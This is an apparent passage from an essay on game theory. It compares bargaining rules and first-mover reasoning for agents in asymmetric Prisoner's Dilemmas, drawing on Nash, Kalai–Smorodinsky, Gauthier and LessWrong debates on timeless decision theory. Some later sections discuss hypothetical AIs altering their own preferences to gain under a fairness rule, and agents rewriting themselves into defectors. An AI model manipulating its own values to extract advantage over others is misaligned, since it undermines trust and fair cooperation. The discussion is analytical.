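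The players could use a rule that gives the symmetric outcome in the original game and also applies to this one. If they keep to equal probabilities, they still get 5 each. If each instead gets the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain over mutual defection, Row gets about 5.01 and Column about 4.95. Both rules give (5, 5) in the symmetric game, so symmetry isn't enough to choose between them. The proof therefore fails after the small change, although the outcome may be almost the same if the players share a rule that responds smoothly to the payoffs.

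When the players' payoffs differ more, the players can disagree about what they would like both to do. Suppose Row's payoffs are 8, 3, 1 and 0, while Column's remain 6, 5, 1 and 0. Row would like both to cooperate with probability 3/4, and Column would like both to cooperate for certain. If each acts on their own answer, Row gets 4.25 and Column gets 3.75. Row would get only 3.25 if both cooperated with probability 3/4.

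Small differences in reasoning matter in a similar way. Suppose the payoffs are symmetric again, but Row is unsure whether Column reasons as it does. If Row defects with probability 0.1, it gains 0.1, but it loses 0.5 if Column makes the same change, so Row benefits on average only if the chance that Column does so is below 20%. Row can therefore do better by always cooperating even when it has considerable doubt about Column, provided that greed in one player is evidence of equal greed in the other, which is a strong assumption. Two programs could be identical except for one number, which sets how much extra each tries to get. If Row's number is 0.1 and Column's is zero, they may well settle on (5.1, 4.5).

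Commenters in another discussion reached a similar result for agents that search for proofs about each other. One said that the result fails when payoffs are slightly unequal, and doubted that a general fix exists, because it would amount to a unique solution to every bargaining problem. Another proposed an agent that cooperates as soon as it proves that cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting, which seemed likely to work with unequal payoffs in games with two moves. But nobody found an obvious way to extend it to more moves without first choosing which outcome the agents should aim for, and mixed strategies add a continuum of moves.

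### Extending the argument beyond symmetric games

Curry and Roemer use multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, which doesn't require the players to do the same thing. In this equilibrium, no player would like to multiply everybody's choice by the same factor. Someone who fishes in a shared lake, for example, works 10% longer only if they would be happy for everyone else to do so too.

This rule doesn't settle the bargaining problem. Suppose Column cooperates for certain and Row cooperates with probability 0.9. If both probabilities are multiplied by r, Row gets 1 + 4.1r and Column gets 1 + 3.5r. Both players want r to be as high as possible, and it can't go above 1 because Column already cooperates for certain, so (5.1, 4.5) is an equilibrium. The same is true whenever Row defects with probability below 0.8, and with the roles reversed, so these equilibria cover the whole bargaining range except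 its two ends. Curry and Roemer state that the only equilibria of this kind in such a game are mutual defection and certain cooperation by both players, but their definition as written doesn't seem to support that.

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny assumes that the players predict each other correctly and act rationally, and that both would still be true if one of them had chosen differently. He then removes outcomes in rounds. In the running example, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so neither would knowingly cooperate for 0. This removes the two outcomes where only one player defects. A player who cooperates is then sure to get 5, while a player who defects gets 1. This removes mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation, which Fourny calls the game's Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

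The argument doesn't need symmetry because it never compares the two players. It uses only the order of the payoffs, so raising Row's temptation payoff to 6.1 makes no difference. Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium and that no other listed outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the idea to games that unfold over time, in which players may not know all the earlier moves.

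But some games have no such equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The first round of elimination removes the crash. Each driver can then guarantee 3 by going straight, so both insist on 3, but no outcome gives 3 to both. Superrational drivers would both swerve. Fourny considers it an advantage that his theory allows a game to have no solution, but Chicken is also a game in which the players disagree about who should give way.

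Fourny also excludes mixed strategies. With T = 8, his method selects mutual cooperation at 3 each, although both players would prefer the 3.25 they could get by randomising. One can try to put mixing back by listing a die roll as a third move, with its expected payoffs, and assuming that the players predict each other's choice of move but not the roll. The result then depends on who has the die:

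| Moves available in the running example | What Fourny's method leaves |
|---|---|
| Both players can only cooperate or defect | (5, 5) |
| Row can also cooperate with probability 0.9 | (5.1, 4.5) |
| Both can also cooperate with probability 0.9 | (5, 5) |
| Both can choose any probability | Every outcome that gives each player at least 1 |

When only Row has the die, the first round leaves Row sure of 5.1 if it rolls and Column sure of 4.5 if it cooperates. Only one outcome gives both players that much. When both can choose any probability, the method stops after the first round. Whatever probability p Row picks, Column might cooperate with probability p/5, which gives Row exactly 1. No choice guarantees more than that, so the entire bargaining range survives. This game violates Fourny's condition that players are never indifferent between two outcomes, so it isn't a counterexample to his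 theorem, but the theorem can't be used to select a point in the range.

Grillo (2026) addresses unequal players more directly. In his theory, each player asks what would happen if the other chose an "alike" strategy, which Grillo defines by how the strategies divide the gains over the uncooperative outcome. He shows that players who reason this way can coordinate on an efficient outcome that is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium. But they must first agree on which divisions count as alike, and for unequal players, agreeing on this already means taking a view about how to share the gains.

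## The view that a fairness rule selects the outcome

Unequal players who must decide how to share the gains could adopt a rule that takes any game's payoffs and returns one outcome. Each player would then choose the probability that leads to that outcome. Economists and mathematicians have proposed such rules since 1950. The best-known rules select the same outcome in the running example, but different outcomes in dilemmas where the players' payoffs differ.

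### Three bargaining rules

All three rules start from a disagreement point, which for now is mutual defection. A player's gain (g1 for Row, g2 for Column) is their payoff minus what they get at the disagreement point.

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who know each other's tastes and are equally good at bargaining. His rule picks the outcome with the largest product, g1 × g2. He derived the product from four conditions:

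- Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome if another one is better for both players.
- Symmetry: if the players' positions are interchangeable, they gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference, because the new numbers describe the same preferences.
- Independence: if the rule picks an outcome and some of the other outcomes then become unavailable, it still picks that outcome.

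Independence is the most disputed of these. Nash defended it by saying that if two people would agree on a bargain, they should also be willing to rule out some of the options they weren't going to use. But under his rule, a player can end up with less because their options improved. Suppose Ann and Bob have three possible outcomes: Ann gains 100 and Bob nothing, Bob gains 100 and Ann nothing, or both gain 80. They can also use lotteries over these outcomes. Nash's rule gives them 80 each. Now add an outcome where Ann gains 100 and Bob gains 75. Whatever Ann gets, Bob can get at least as much as before, and sometimes more. But Nash's rule now picks the new outcome, because 100 × 75 is more than 80 × 80, and Bob gets 5 less.

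In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that avoids this. Each player has an ideal gain, the most they could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. If the ideal gains are a1 and a2, the rule picks the efficient outcome at which g1/a1 = g2/a2, so both players get the same fraction of their ideal gain. With or without the new outcome, Ann and Bob each have an ideal gain of 100, and the rule gives them 80 each.

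*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies this rule to models that have to serve several groups of people, and lists the four conditions that define it. Three are Nash's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The fourth, individual monotonicity, replaces his independence condition. It requires that Bob not lose if Ann's ideal gain stays the same and Bob can get at least as much as before for every amount that Ann might get. The paper also shows that the rule maximises the smaller of the two fractions, so it helps whoever has the smaller share of what they could have had.

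The equal-gains rule, which Kalai analysed in 1977, gives both players the same gain, g1 = g2, and makes that gain as large as possible. It is symmetric and, in these games, efficient. It also satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, under which new options never make either player worse off, but it does not satisfy scale invariance.

In the running example, when Row defects with probability e and Column cooperates for certain, the gains are 4 + e and 4 − 5e, which are equal only when e is zero. Both ideal gains are 4.8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also requires equal gains. The Nash product is 16 − 16e − 5e², which is highest when e is zero. The same calculations apply when Column defects instead. All three rules therefore pick (5, 5), and any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must do the same.

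The rules disagree once the game is no longer symmetric. Suppose Row's temptation payoff rises from 6 to 10 and nothing else changes. The equal-gains rule still selects (5, 5). Nash's rule does too, because the product of the gains is now (4 + 5e)(4 − 5e), or 16 − 25e², which is largest at e = 0. But Row's ideal gain has risen from 4.8 to 8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to (6, 4), where each player gets five eighths of their ideal gain. Someone who accepts independence will object that Row gets more because of lopsided outcomes that nobody was going to choose. Someone who prefers monotonicity can answer that Row now gives up 4 by accepting (5, 5) when its best hope was 9, while Column gives up only 0.8.

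### An asymmetric dilemma

In the next game, Row has less to gain from mutual cooperation than Column and a much larger temptation.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is still a pure dilemma, since (10 − 4)(6 − 5) = 6 is less than (4 − 0)(5 − 0) = 20. So in every efficient outcome, at least one player cooperates for certain. If Row defects with probability e and Column always cooperates, Row gets 4 + 6e and Column gets 5 − 5e. Column's payoff falls to its security level of 1 when e is 0.8, and Row then gets 8.8. If Column instead defects with probability f and Row always cooperates, Row gets 4 − 4f and Column gets 5 + f. Row's payoff falls to its security level when f is 0.75, and Column then gets 5.75.

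| | Probability that Row defects | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Equal gains | 0.09 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Nash | 0.15 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.25 | 5.51 | 3.74 |

Mutual cooperation is efficient here, but none of the three rules selects it, each for a different reason. The equal-gains rule does not select it because Column would gain 4 and Row only 3. To equalize the gains, Row defects with probability e, where 3 + 6e = 4 − 5e, so e = 1/11.

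Nash's rule maximizes the product of the players' gains, so it depends on percentage changes. If Row defects with probability 0.01, Row's gain rises from 3 to 3.06, or by 2%, while Column's falls from 4 to 3.95, or by 1.25%. The product rises as long as Row's percentage gain is larger than Column's percentage loss. If Row defects with probability e, the product is (3 + 6e)(4 − 5e) = 12 + 9e − 30e², which peaks at e = 0.15. In the running example, the same first step would have raised Row's gain by 0.25% and lowered Column's by 1.25%, so Nash's rule didn't select it.

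The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the outcome that gives both players the same fraction of their ideal gains, the most each could hope for. Row's ideal gain is 7.8 and Column's is 4.75. Mutual cooperation gives Row 38% of its ideal gain and Column 84%. The fractions are equal, at about 58%, when (3 + 6e)/7.8 = (4 − 5e)/4.75, so e is about 0.251.

This game also shows how Nash's proof works. Dividing Row's gains by 3.9 and Column's by 3.25 gives new units in which each player gains exactly 1 at the outcome Nash's rule picks. In these units, the two gains add up to 2 at every outcome in which Column always cooperates, and to less than 2 everywhere else. A larger game that allowed any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less would be symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry would require a gain of 1 each. By independence, the players must still choose that outcome when only the original options are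 available. By scale invariance, going back to the old units doesn't change which outcome they choose.

Nash assumes that the players can agree on any lottery over outcomes, but in a pure dilemma like this one, private randomisation is enough.

### Whether the players' payoffs can be compared

Doubling all of Column's payoffs in the asymmetric dilemma leaves Column's preferences among outcomes and lotteries unchanged. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still select the same probabilities. But equal gains now requires 3 + 6e = 8 − 10e, so Row's probability of defecting rises from 0.09 to 0.31, and Column's payoff in the old units falls from 4.55 to 3.44. With suitable units for the two players, the equal-gains rule can pick almost any point in the bargaining range.

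The equal-gains rule therefore needs a common unit for both players' payoffs, and the other two rules don't. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a division that runs through all of bargaining theory. On one view, payoffs only represent a single person's preferences, and comparing them across people is meaningless. On the other, they measure something real on a common scale, such as how much each person would pay for a share of a pie. Nash took the first view. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions, and his rule picks a trade in which Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean that Bill does better than Jack, because each number is on its owner's private scale.

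Even in the running example, the equal-gains result depends on measuring both players' payoffs on a common scale. The table shows the same numbers for both players, but if only preferences matter, Column's payoffs could be doubled to 12, 10, 2 and 0. The equal-gains rule would then give Row 5.36 and Column 3.18 in the original units. Nash's rule would still pick mutual cooperation, because his symmetry condition applies whenever some choice of units makes the game symmetric.

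Participants in a LessWrong discussion in July 2009 disagreed about whether it is legitimate to compare how well off different agents are. One thought that people mistake a practical difficulty for an impossibility, since a speck of dust in Adam's eye is plainly less bad than Eve being tortured. That participant wanted a fairness rule to take into account whether one player is already much better off than the other. Another replied that an agent who cooperates only to advance its own goals cares about how the other agent will act, which depends on the other's preferences and not on the scale someone uses to write them down. Both points seem right, but the first is about what would be fair and the second is about what a self-interested agent needs to know. An agent like the paperclip machine has no reason to care whether humanity is worse off on a common scale, even if such a scale exists.

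Allowing comparisons also creates more rules to choose from. One is equal sacrifice, which leaves each player the same amount below their best outcome in the range. In the asymmetric dilemma, this gives Row 6.21 and Column 3.16. Another is to maximise the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 9 + e when Row defects with probability e, so this rule selects the largest e in the range, which gives (8.8, 1) and leaves Column with nothing beyond its security level. Column would therefore argue for equal gains, and Row for equal sacrifice or maximising the sum.

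Nalebuff (2019) finds it hard to justify putting equal gains before equal sacrifices or the reverse, because any argument for one can be turned around to support the other. He notes that the players can always end up at the disagreement point, where both gain zero, but usually can't both have their ideal outcome, where both sacrifice zero. This gives gains a slightly firmer starting point. Still, a player considering an offer looks at both what it contains and what they would give up by accepting it.

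Rachmilevitch tries to narrow the choice by treating equal gains, equal sacrifice and the greatest sum as three legitimate opinions about what is fair. He argues that a rule should never give a player less than the lowest payoff that player would get under any of the three. He proves that a two-player rule that doesn't depend on the units of payoff and responds continuously to the options meets this requirement in every game if and only if it never gives a player less than the lower of their Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. In the asymmetric dilemma, such a rule must choose a value of e between 0.15 and 0.25.

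Only Nash's rule remains if we add the condition that the agreement shouldn't change when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. The players might, for example, secure half of their gains today and bargain over the rest tomorrow. Under Nash's rule, the asymmetric dilemma still ends at e = 0.15. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the final value of e falls from 0.25 to 0.22, so Column benefits from bargaining in two stages and Row would insist on a single stage. This gives Nash's rule an advantage when players can bargain in stages, but agents who never communicate and choose once have less reason to care about it.

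Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among rules that satisfy symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of efficiency, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. Anyone who accepts the shared conditions therefore has to give up either independence or monotonicity.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

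The gains so far are all relative to mutual defection. Nash's original theory doesn't justify that baseline, because he only considered cases in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. Barter is such a case, since each person keeps their own goods if the talks fail. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can harm Column without its consent, because Column loses 5 if it cooperates while Row defects.

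Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases in which the players can make threats. Each player first chooses a threat that they must carry out if bargaining fails, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. Each player wants this point to be good for themselves and bad for the other, since both improve their share of the bargain. These aims usually conflict, but defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma achieves both, because it raises a player's own payoff and lowers the other's, whatever the other does. Both players therefore threaten to defect, so the disagreement point is still mutual defection.

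This depends on the players having only two moves. Suppose that in the asymmetric dilemma Row can also sabotage Column, which gives Row 0 and Column −4 whatever Column does. Sabotage is worse for Row than mutual defection. But if Row can threaten it, the disagreement point moves to (0, −4), and Nash's rule picks e = 0.57, with payoffs of 7.4 for Row and 2.17 for Column. Row gains 2.5 from the threat, even though it would never want to carry it out. Whether Column has to take the threat seriously depends on whether Row can commit to it, which is part of the first-mover problem.

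A fairness rule that rewards sabotage may seem unfair. One response is to choose the disagreement point on moral grounds, setting it at what the players would have if neither had harmed the other. The standard payoff table doesn't contain that information, because mutual defection could represent two strangers leaving each other alone or robbing each other.

### A fairness rule for programs that read each other

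The 2009 LessWrong discussion began with a post by the commenter who had used quines to make programs cooperate. If such programs also share a source of random numbers, they can play any combination of moves that they all accept, while staying just as aggressive towards programs that don't accept the plan. In the post, the commenter tried to supply the missing division rule.

The post proposed a rule that doesn't compare payoffs between players. The rule measures each player's payoffs as fractions of the range between the lowest and highest payoffs that player gets in any efficient outcome, then picks the outcome where the fractions add up to the most. In the asymmetric dilemma, Row's range runs from 0 to 10 and Column's from 0 to 6. Mutual cooperation scores 4/10 + 5/6, or about 1.23, and each one-sided defection scores 1. So the rule picks (4, 5), which none of the three older rules picks.

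The rule picks mutual cooperation in nearly every other pure dilemma too. The two one-sided defections always score the same, and the condition that makes a dilemma pure puts mutual cooperation on or above the straight line between them. If it is exactly on the line, all the efficient outcomes tie and the rule gives no answer. The author recognised this gap and gave the division of a dollar as another example. A participant pointed out that when the efficient outcomes lie almost on a straight line, a tiny bulge near one end can make the rule give one player nearly everything, and a tiny bulge near the other end can make it give nearly everything to the other player. The participant suggested instead choosing the outcome at which the players' fractions are equal, which is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The author agreed that the instability was serious.

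Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. In his view, there is no outside viewpoint from which an outcome is good and fair. There are only agents who each want to maximise their own payoff, run the same basic decision algorithm, and know that their choices are therefore correlated. He wanted to know how that kind of reasoning extends to asymmetric games. On this view, a fairness rule imposed from outside can't be the answer, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff needs a reason to follow it.

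Wei Dai replied that the proposed rule could be such a shared decision algorithm. Each agent would work out the outcome that is good and fair for everyone who uses the algorithm, and then do its part. The calculation would leave out anyone who didn't use the algorithm, and they would presumably end up with less. The agents would therefore follow the rule out of self-interest, and nobody outside the game would have to judge whether the outcome was fair.

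Wei Dai then noticed that the proposed rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that Row can also walk away in the running example, which gives Row 5.5 and Column 1 whatever Column does. This outcome isn't efficient, because Row would get 5.6 and Column 2 if Column always cooperated and Row defected with probability 0.6. The rule depends only on the efficient outcomes, so adding the new option doesn't change its result, which is still 5 for each player. Row does better by walking away. The author at first answered that no algorithm could punish a player in that position. Wei Dai replied that punishment isn't needed, but that the solution has to offer such a player more than they can get alone. The author accepted this and amended the post to say that any rule that depends only on the efficient outcomes won't give players a reason to adopt it.

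The older rules pass this test because they include a disagreement point, as another participant later remarked. If Row can get 5.5 alone, the disagreement point is (5.5, 1). Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give Row 5.65 and Column 1.75, and the equal-gains rule gives Row 5.75 and Column 1.25, so Row does better under all three than alone.

Wei Dai raised another, more general difficulty. AI systems might be able to change their own preferences before the bargaining starts, and a rule that takes preferences as input gives them a reason to do so. Under the post's rule, a player could sometimes gain by valuing its favourite outcome less, since a narrower range gives its payoffs more weight. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a player can gain by valuing its favourite outcome more. If Row changed its preferences in the running example so that it valued defecting alone at 10 instead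 of 6, the rule would have Row defect with probability 0.2. Judged by its original preferences, Row would get 5.2 instead of 5, and Column would get 4. The post's author didn't think this was a grave objection, because players can usually manipulate games of this kind by handicapping themselves in advance. Wei Dai suggested working out how each player would want to alter its preferences and applying the rule to the altered ones. But what one player would want depends on what the other does, so this creates another game to solve.

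Even without such manipulation, Wei Dai's reading answers only half of Yudkowsky's objection. It explains why an agent would follow a rule that the others already follow and enforce. If everyone else uses Nash's rule and defects against agents that don't, Row gets 4.9 in the asymmetric dilemma by conforming and 1 by holding out for more. But an agent would also do better by conforming if the established rule were the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, or one that simply gives Row 8.7. Self-interest keeps any of these rules in place once it is established, so it doesn't explain why the agents would have one rather than another.

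### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to derive both the fairness rule and the willingness to follow it from self-interest. He begins his argument for the willingness to follow it with the Foole, a character in Hobbes who accepts that it can be rational to make an agreement but denies that it is rational to keep one when breaking it would serve him better.

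Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves their interests, and so defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, provided that the outcome is efficient and close to fair. If people can see each other's dispositions well enough, constrained maximisers cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. In the running example, constrained maximisers each get 5 when they meet, and straightforward maximisers get 1. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that someone who has done so for good reasons acts rationally by cooperating.

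His standard of fairness is minimax relative concession. A player's concession is the fraction of their ideal gain that they don't get, and the fair outcome makes the largest concession as small as possible. With two players and the same disagreement point, this is equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because minimizing the largest concession also maximizes the smallest fraction of their ideal gain that either player gets. In the asymmetric dilemma, both players concede about 42%.

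Gauthier rules out disagreement points based on threats or on what people have taken from each other by force. His proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, compared with what each would have had without any interaction. Suppose that Row and Column would each have had 2 if they had never met, and that mutual defection gives them 1 because they damage each other's property. Measured from (2, 2), the fair outcome in the asymmetric dilemma is (5.2, 4) instead of (5.51, 3.74). The proviso would also make Row's threat of sabotage worthless. Many people will find this fairer, but it is harder to show that a purely self-interested Row should agree to it, since Row does better when bargaining starts from mutual defection.

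The argument for constrained maximisation also fails to single out fair terms. It shows that someone who cooperates on fair terms does better than a straightforward maximiser, who never cooperates. But in the running example, someone who cooperates only if they get at least 5.5 also does much better than the straightforward maximiser's 1 when they meet someone who will accept 2.5. The same comparison favours cooperation on any terms that give a player more than 1, which is the whole interior of the bargaining range. Constrained maximisation therefore can't solve the bargaining problem, because the disposition can't be specified until that problem is solved.

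Gauthier argues that people who will cooperate on any terms better than nothing invite others to offer them very little, so it is better to insist on terms that are nearly fair. This is a good reason for Column to refuse 1.5, but Row could use the same argument to justify refusing 5 if Row has a different idea of what it is owed. The argument supports having some minimum, but Gauthier's case for where to set it rests on his theory of rational bargaining. Someone who prefers independence to monotonicity will reject that theory and set a different minimum, and two constrained maximisers with different minimums may refuse to cooperate with each other.

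Gauthier's constrained maximisers also accept outcomes that are only "nearly" fair, since they would otherwise lose many useful bargains over small differences. If Row knows that Column will accept anything within 10% of its fair payoff, Row can hold out for (5.1, 4.5) in the running example. Row then has no reason to offer the fair terms, even if both players agree on what they are.

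## The view that whoever moves first selects the outcome

The player whose strategy comes first can claim nearly all the gains while the other adapts, so one can ask whose strategy that is instead of looking for a fair outcome. But it is difficult to say which strategy comes first when each player predicts the other.

### An ultimatum in the running example

Suppose Row issues the kind of ultimatum described earlier, saying it will cooperate with probability 0.21 if Column cooperates for certain, and defect otherwise. Column gets 1.05 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing. If Column accepts, Row gets 5.79.

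Under TDT, Column should accept, because Row's behaviour depends only on Column's choice, just as the driver's depends only on the hitchhiker's in Parfit's Hitchhiker. A TDT hitchhiker would pay any sum it values less than its life, not just $100, so a driver who knew this could ask for nearly everything the hitchhiker owned. A causal decision theorist in Column's place would defect if its choice had no causal effect on Row's, and both players would get 1. Row therefore gains from the ultimatum only against an agent that adapts to it, as TDT agents do.

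The ultimatum game in economics has this structure. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, so a proposer who expects this keeps $9. In Chicken, a driver can throw the steering wheel out the window in full view of the other, who must then swerve or crash. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) discusses many such cases and argues that people can gain bargaining power by giving up some of their own options.

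In Chicken, a driver only has to commit to going straight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row commits to a move or to a fixed probability, Column defects whatever Row has chosen. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the same point, that one-sided, unconditional commitments can't bring about mutual cooperation. Row's ultimatum therefore has to be conditional, like the programs that cooperate only with their own copies, and Column has to know about it.

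*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) formally models irrevocable commitments that can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Smart contracts, which are self-executing programs that other parties can read, come close to such commitments. In the paper's story about Britain and an enemy, Britain has to respond to commitments the enemy has already made, and the commitments decide in advance what would have been a game of many moves.

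If both players can issue ultimatums, choosing a policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game of Chicken. Suppose each player either cooperates for certain or issues the ultimatum above:

| | Column cooperates | Column issues the ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1.05, 5.79 |
| **Row issues the ultimatum** | 5.79, 1.05 | 1, 1 |

If both players issue ultimatums, neither cooperates with certainty, so both defect. Each player wants to issue the ultimatum if the other will give in, and to give in if the other won't. If neither can react to the other, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise, and each gives in only about 6% of the time and expects a payoff of about 1.29. With a milder ultimatum that asks for 5.1 and leaves the other player 4.5, each gives in about 97% of the time and expects about 4.99. So players who compete to be first lose very little if they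 ask for little, but they lose most of the gains from cooperation if they ask for nearly everything.

### Being first without a clock

The order in which players commit can differ from the order in which they act, even in ordinary bargaining. *Information Bargaining* (2025) considers a sender who has private information and decides how to reveal it to a receiver, who then acts. In the standard model, the sender commits first and a rational receiver complies. The paper argues that earlier work conflated two of the sender's advantages, knowing more and proposing first. Although the receiver acts last, it could instead commit first, for example by fixing in advance which signals it will act on.

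*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines being first without reference to time. An agent shows "first mover rationality" if it makes the choice that would be best if the others adapted to it. The agent needs beliefs about which parts of its surroundings are agents and what they want, because it expects only agents to respond. This precisely defines a way of reasoning, but it doesn't settle who is first. Row and Column can both reason this way, in which case both issue the ultimatum and each gets 1.

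### Wei Dai's three-player game

Yudkowsky and Wei Dai argued about the order of decisions in August 2009, in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The post claimed that TDT is reflectively consistent for problems where the payoff depends on the agent's algorithm only through the type of decision it produces. This means that a TDT agent facing such problems would have no reason to change its decision theory, even if it could rewrite itself.

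Wei Dai offered a counterexample. Omega, the forum's usual name for a very powerful and honest predictor, runs a game with three players. Two are AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves; one wants paperclips and the other wants staples. You design the third player, and the two AIs read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the running example, and doesn't tell them whom they are facing.

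If you submit a causal agent, it will defect. Each TDT AI is equally likely to face your agent or the other AI. The AIs expect 2.5 each if they cooperate (half of 5 plus half of 0) and 1 each if they defect. So they cooperate, and your agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a TDT agent instead, everybody cooperates and it gets 5. You therefore do better by submitting the causal agent, even if you run TDT yourself. Wei Dai concluded that a TDT agent who had to play in person would rewrite itself into something that defects.

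Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class of problems in his claim, because the AIs respond to how your decision depends on theirs and not directly to your decision. He also asked why the AIs should put up with the causal agent. They could adopt a rule of defecting whenever you submit one, to give you a reason to submit a TDT agent. The result then depends on whether your choice or their rule comes first:

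| What comes first | What you submit | Your agent's payoff | Each AI's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your choice, and the AIs adapt | Causal agent | 6 | 2.5 |
| The AIs' rule, and you adapt | TDT agent | 5 | 5 |
| Neither side adapts | Causal agent | 1 | 1 |

Wei Dai saw two equilibria in this and asked how to choose between them. He then tried to settle the order by changing the game so that Omega builds the AIs after you have designed your agent, writes your agent's code into their beliefs, and doesn't tell them about you. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could still infer that somebody had chosen a defecting agent because of how the AIs were likely to respond. In a further version, the AIs try to deter you from rewriting yourself by threatening to defect, and you try to deter them by being determined to do it anyway. Wei Dai couldn't say who would win. Yudkowsky acknowledged that TDT's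 incompleteness about logical ordering was "the real key issue here".

#### The card that says "defect"

Yudkowsky compared the causal agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. A card that nobody wrote does come first, since it can't respond to anything. But for the same reason it can't adapt to more complicated situations, and a causal agent loses in Newcomb's Problem because it is similarly inflexible. If you choose the card because you expect the AIs to cooperate anyway, your choice depends on theirs, so it is no longer obvious that yours comes first, and assuming that it does assumes the conclusion.

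This is a good reply to a designer who reasons about the AIs, but not to a card without an author. Another commenter imagined two universes full of TDT agents. In one, a child called Alice is born and also runs TDT. In the other, a random mutation makes a child called Bob a causal decision theorist, although he looks like everybody else. Bob defects against his neighbours all his life and does better than Alice. Nobody chose the mutation, so the neighbours have no plan to deter. The commenter asked what would keep the number of Bobs small. Curry and Roemer's model suggests the same problem, since its conditional cooperators either stop cooperating or die out when they can't recognise each other.

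Wei Dai had imagined a similar case under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which a player has a brain lesion that makes him defect but doesn't affect his ability to build AIs. One answer was that this player is just lucky. Others can't copy him by giving themselves lesions, because that would be a deliberate choice to defect, and everyone who reasons the same way would make the same choice.

Yudkowsky thought that a small group might benefit from defecting if its members' decisions were correlated with one another but not with the rest of the population's. In the running example, suppose the group makes up a share s of the population, everybody else cooperates, and players can't tell who belongs to the group. A member who defects meets another member with probability s, so the expected payoff is 6 − 5s. If the group cooperated, each member would get 5. Defecting is therefore better for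 the group only if it makes up less than a fifth of the population. Many small groups that reason this way count as one large group, so this limit applies to their combined share.

Vladimir Nesov, from whom Wei Dai had taken the term "bargaining" for this problem, argued more generally that an agent that makes itself look like a causal agent is still suspected of doing so on purpose, and that the disguise becomes less credible as more agents try it. First-mover positions are therefore limited, and agents have to decide among themselves who will occupy them. Wei Dai called this a step towards solving the bargaining problem, but dividing up the positions is a new bargaining problem, because each player would like one.

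### Logical order and "stupid winners"

Wei Dai accepted that the order of decisions in time was no use for agents like these, and proposed a logical order based on the ability to simulate. If Column has Row's source code and enough computing power to work out what Row will do, but Row can't do the same to Column, then Row comes logically first. Row can treat Column's decision as depending on its own, while Column has to take Row's decision as given.

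The proposal would settle the order in many cases, but with an odd result. In the running example, Row issues its ultimatum, and Column discovers it by simulating Row and settles for 1.05. Row gets almost everything because it is the less capable agent. Wei Dai called such agents "stupid winners" and asked whether TDT had a reasonable explanation for them. He also wondered whether he was like a two-boxer who demands to know why the one-boxers keep getting rich.

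Yudkowsky's approach rests on the intuition that more computing power, knowledge or self-control shouldn't harm a rational agent. If simulating Row is bad for Column, Column can leave the extra power unused. Wei Dai doubted that a TDT agent could do this. Column's decision to think less might be correlated with the same decision by Row, and Row might not trust a Column it can't simulate. A player who lacks the extra power, and whose opponent knows it, has neither problem.

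Yudkowsky answered that computing power was a distraction, since TDT needs very little of it on simple problems. In the cases he could analyse, the loop in which each agent simulates the other simulating it ends quickly, and an agent too weak to complete the loop can't use TDT at all. He also took the fact that both agents want to be logically first as strong evidence that neither will be. In his view, the solution doesn't involve any fixed order that applies to all agents.

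That argument makes a fixed order less plausible but leaves open what happens instead. A follow-up comment suggested mixed strategies, by analogy with games in which both players choose at once. With the ultimatums in the table above, that is the equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is 1.29. This would keep the capable agent from losing to the weak one, but both would get little more than they do from mutual defection.

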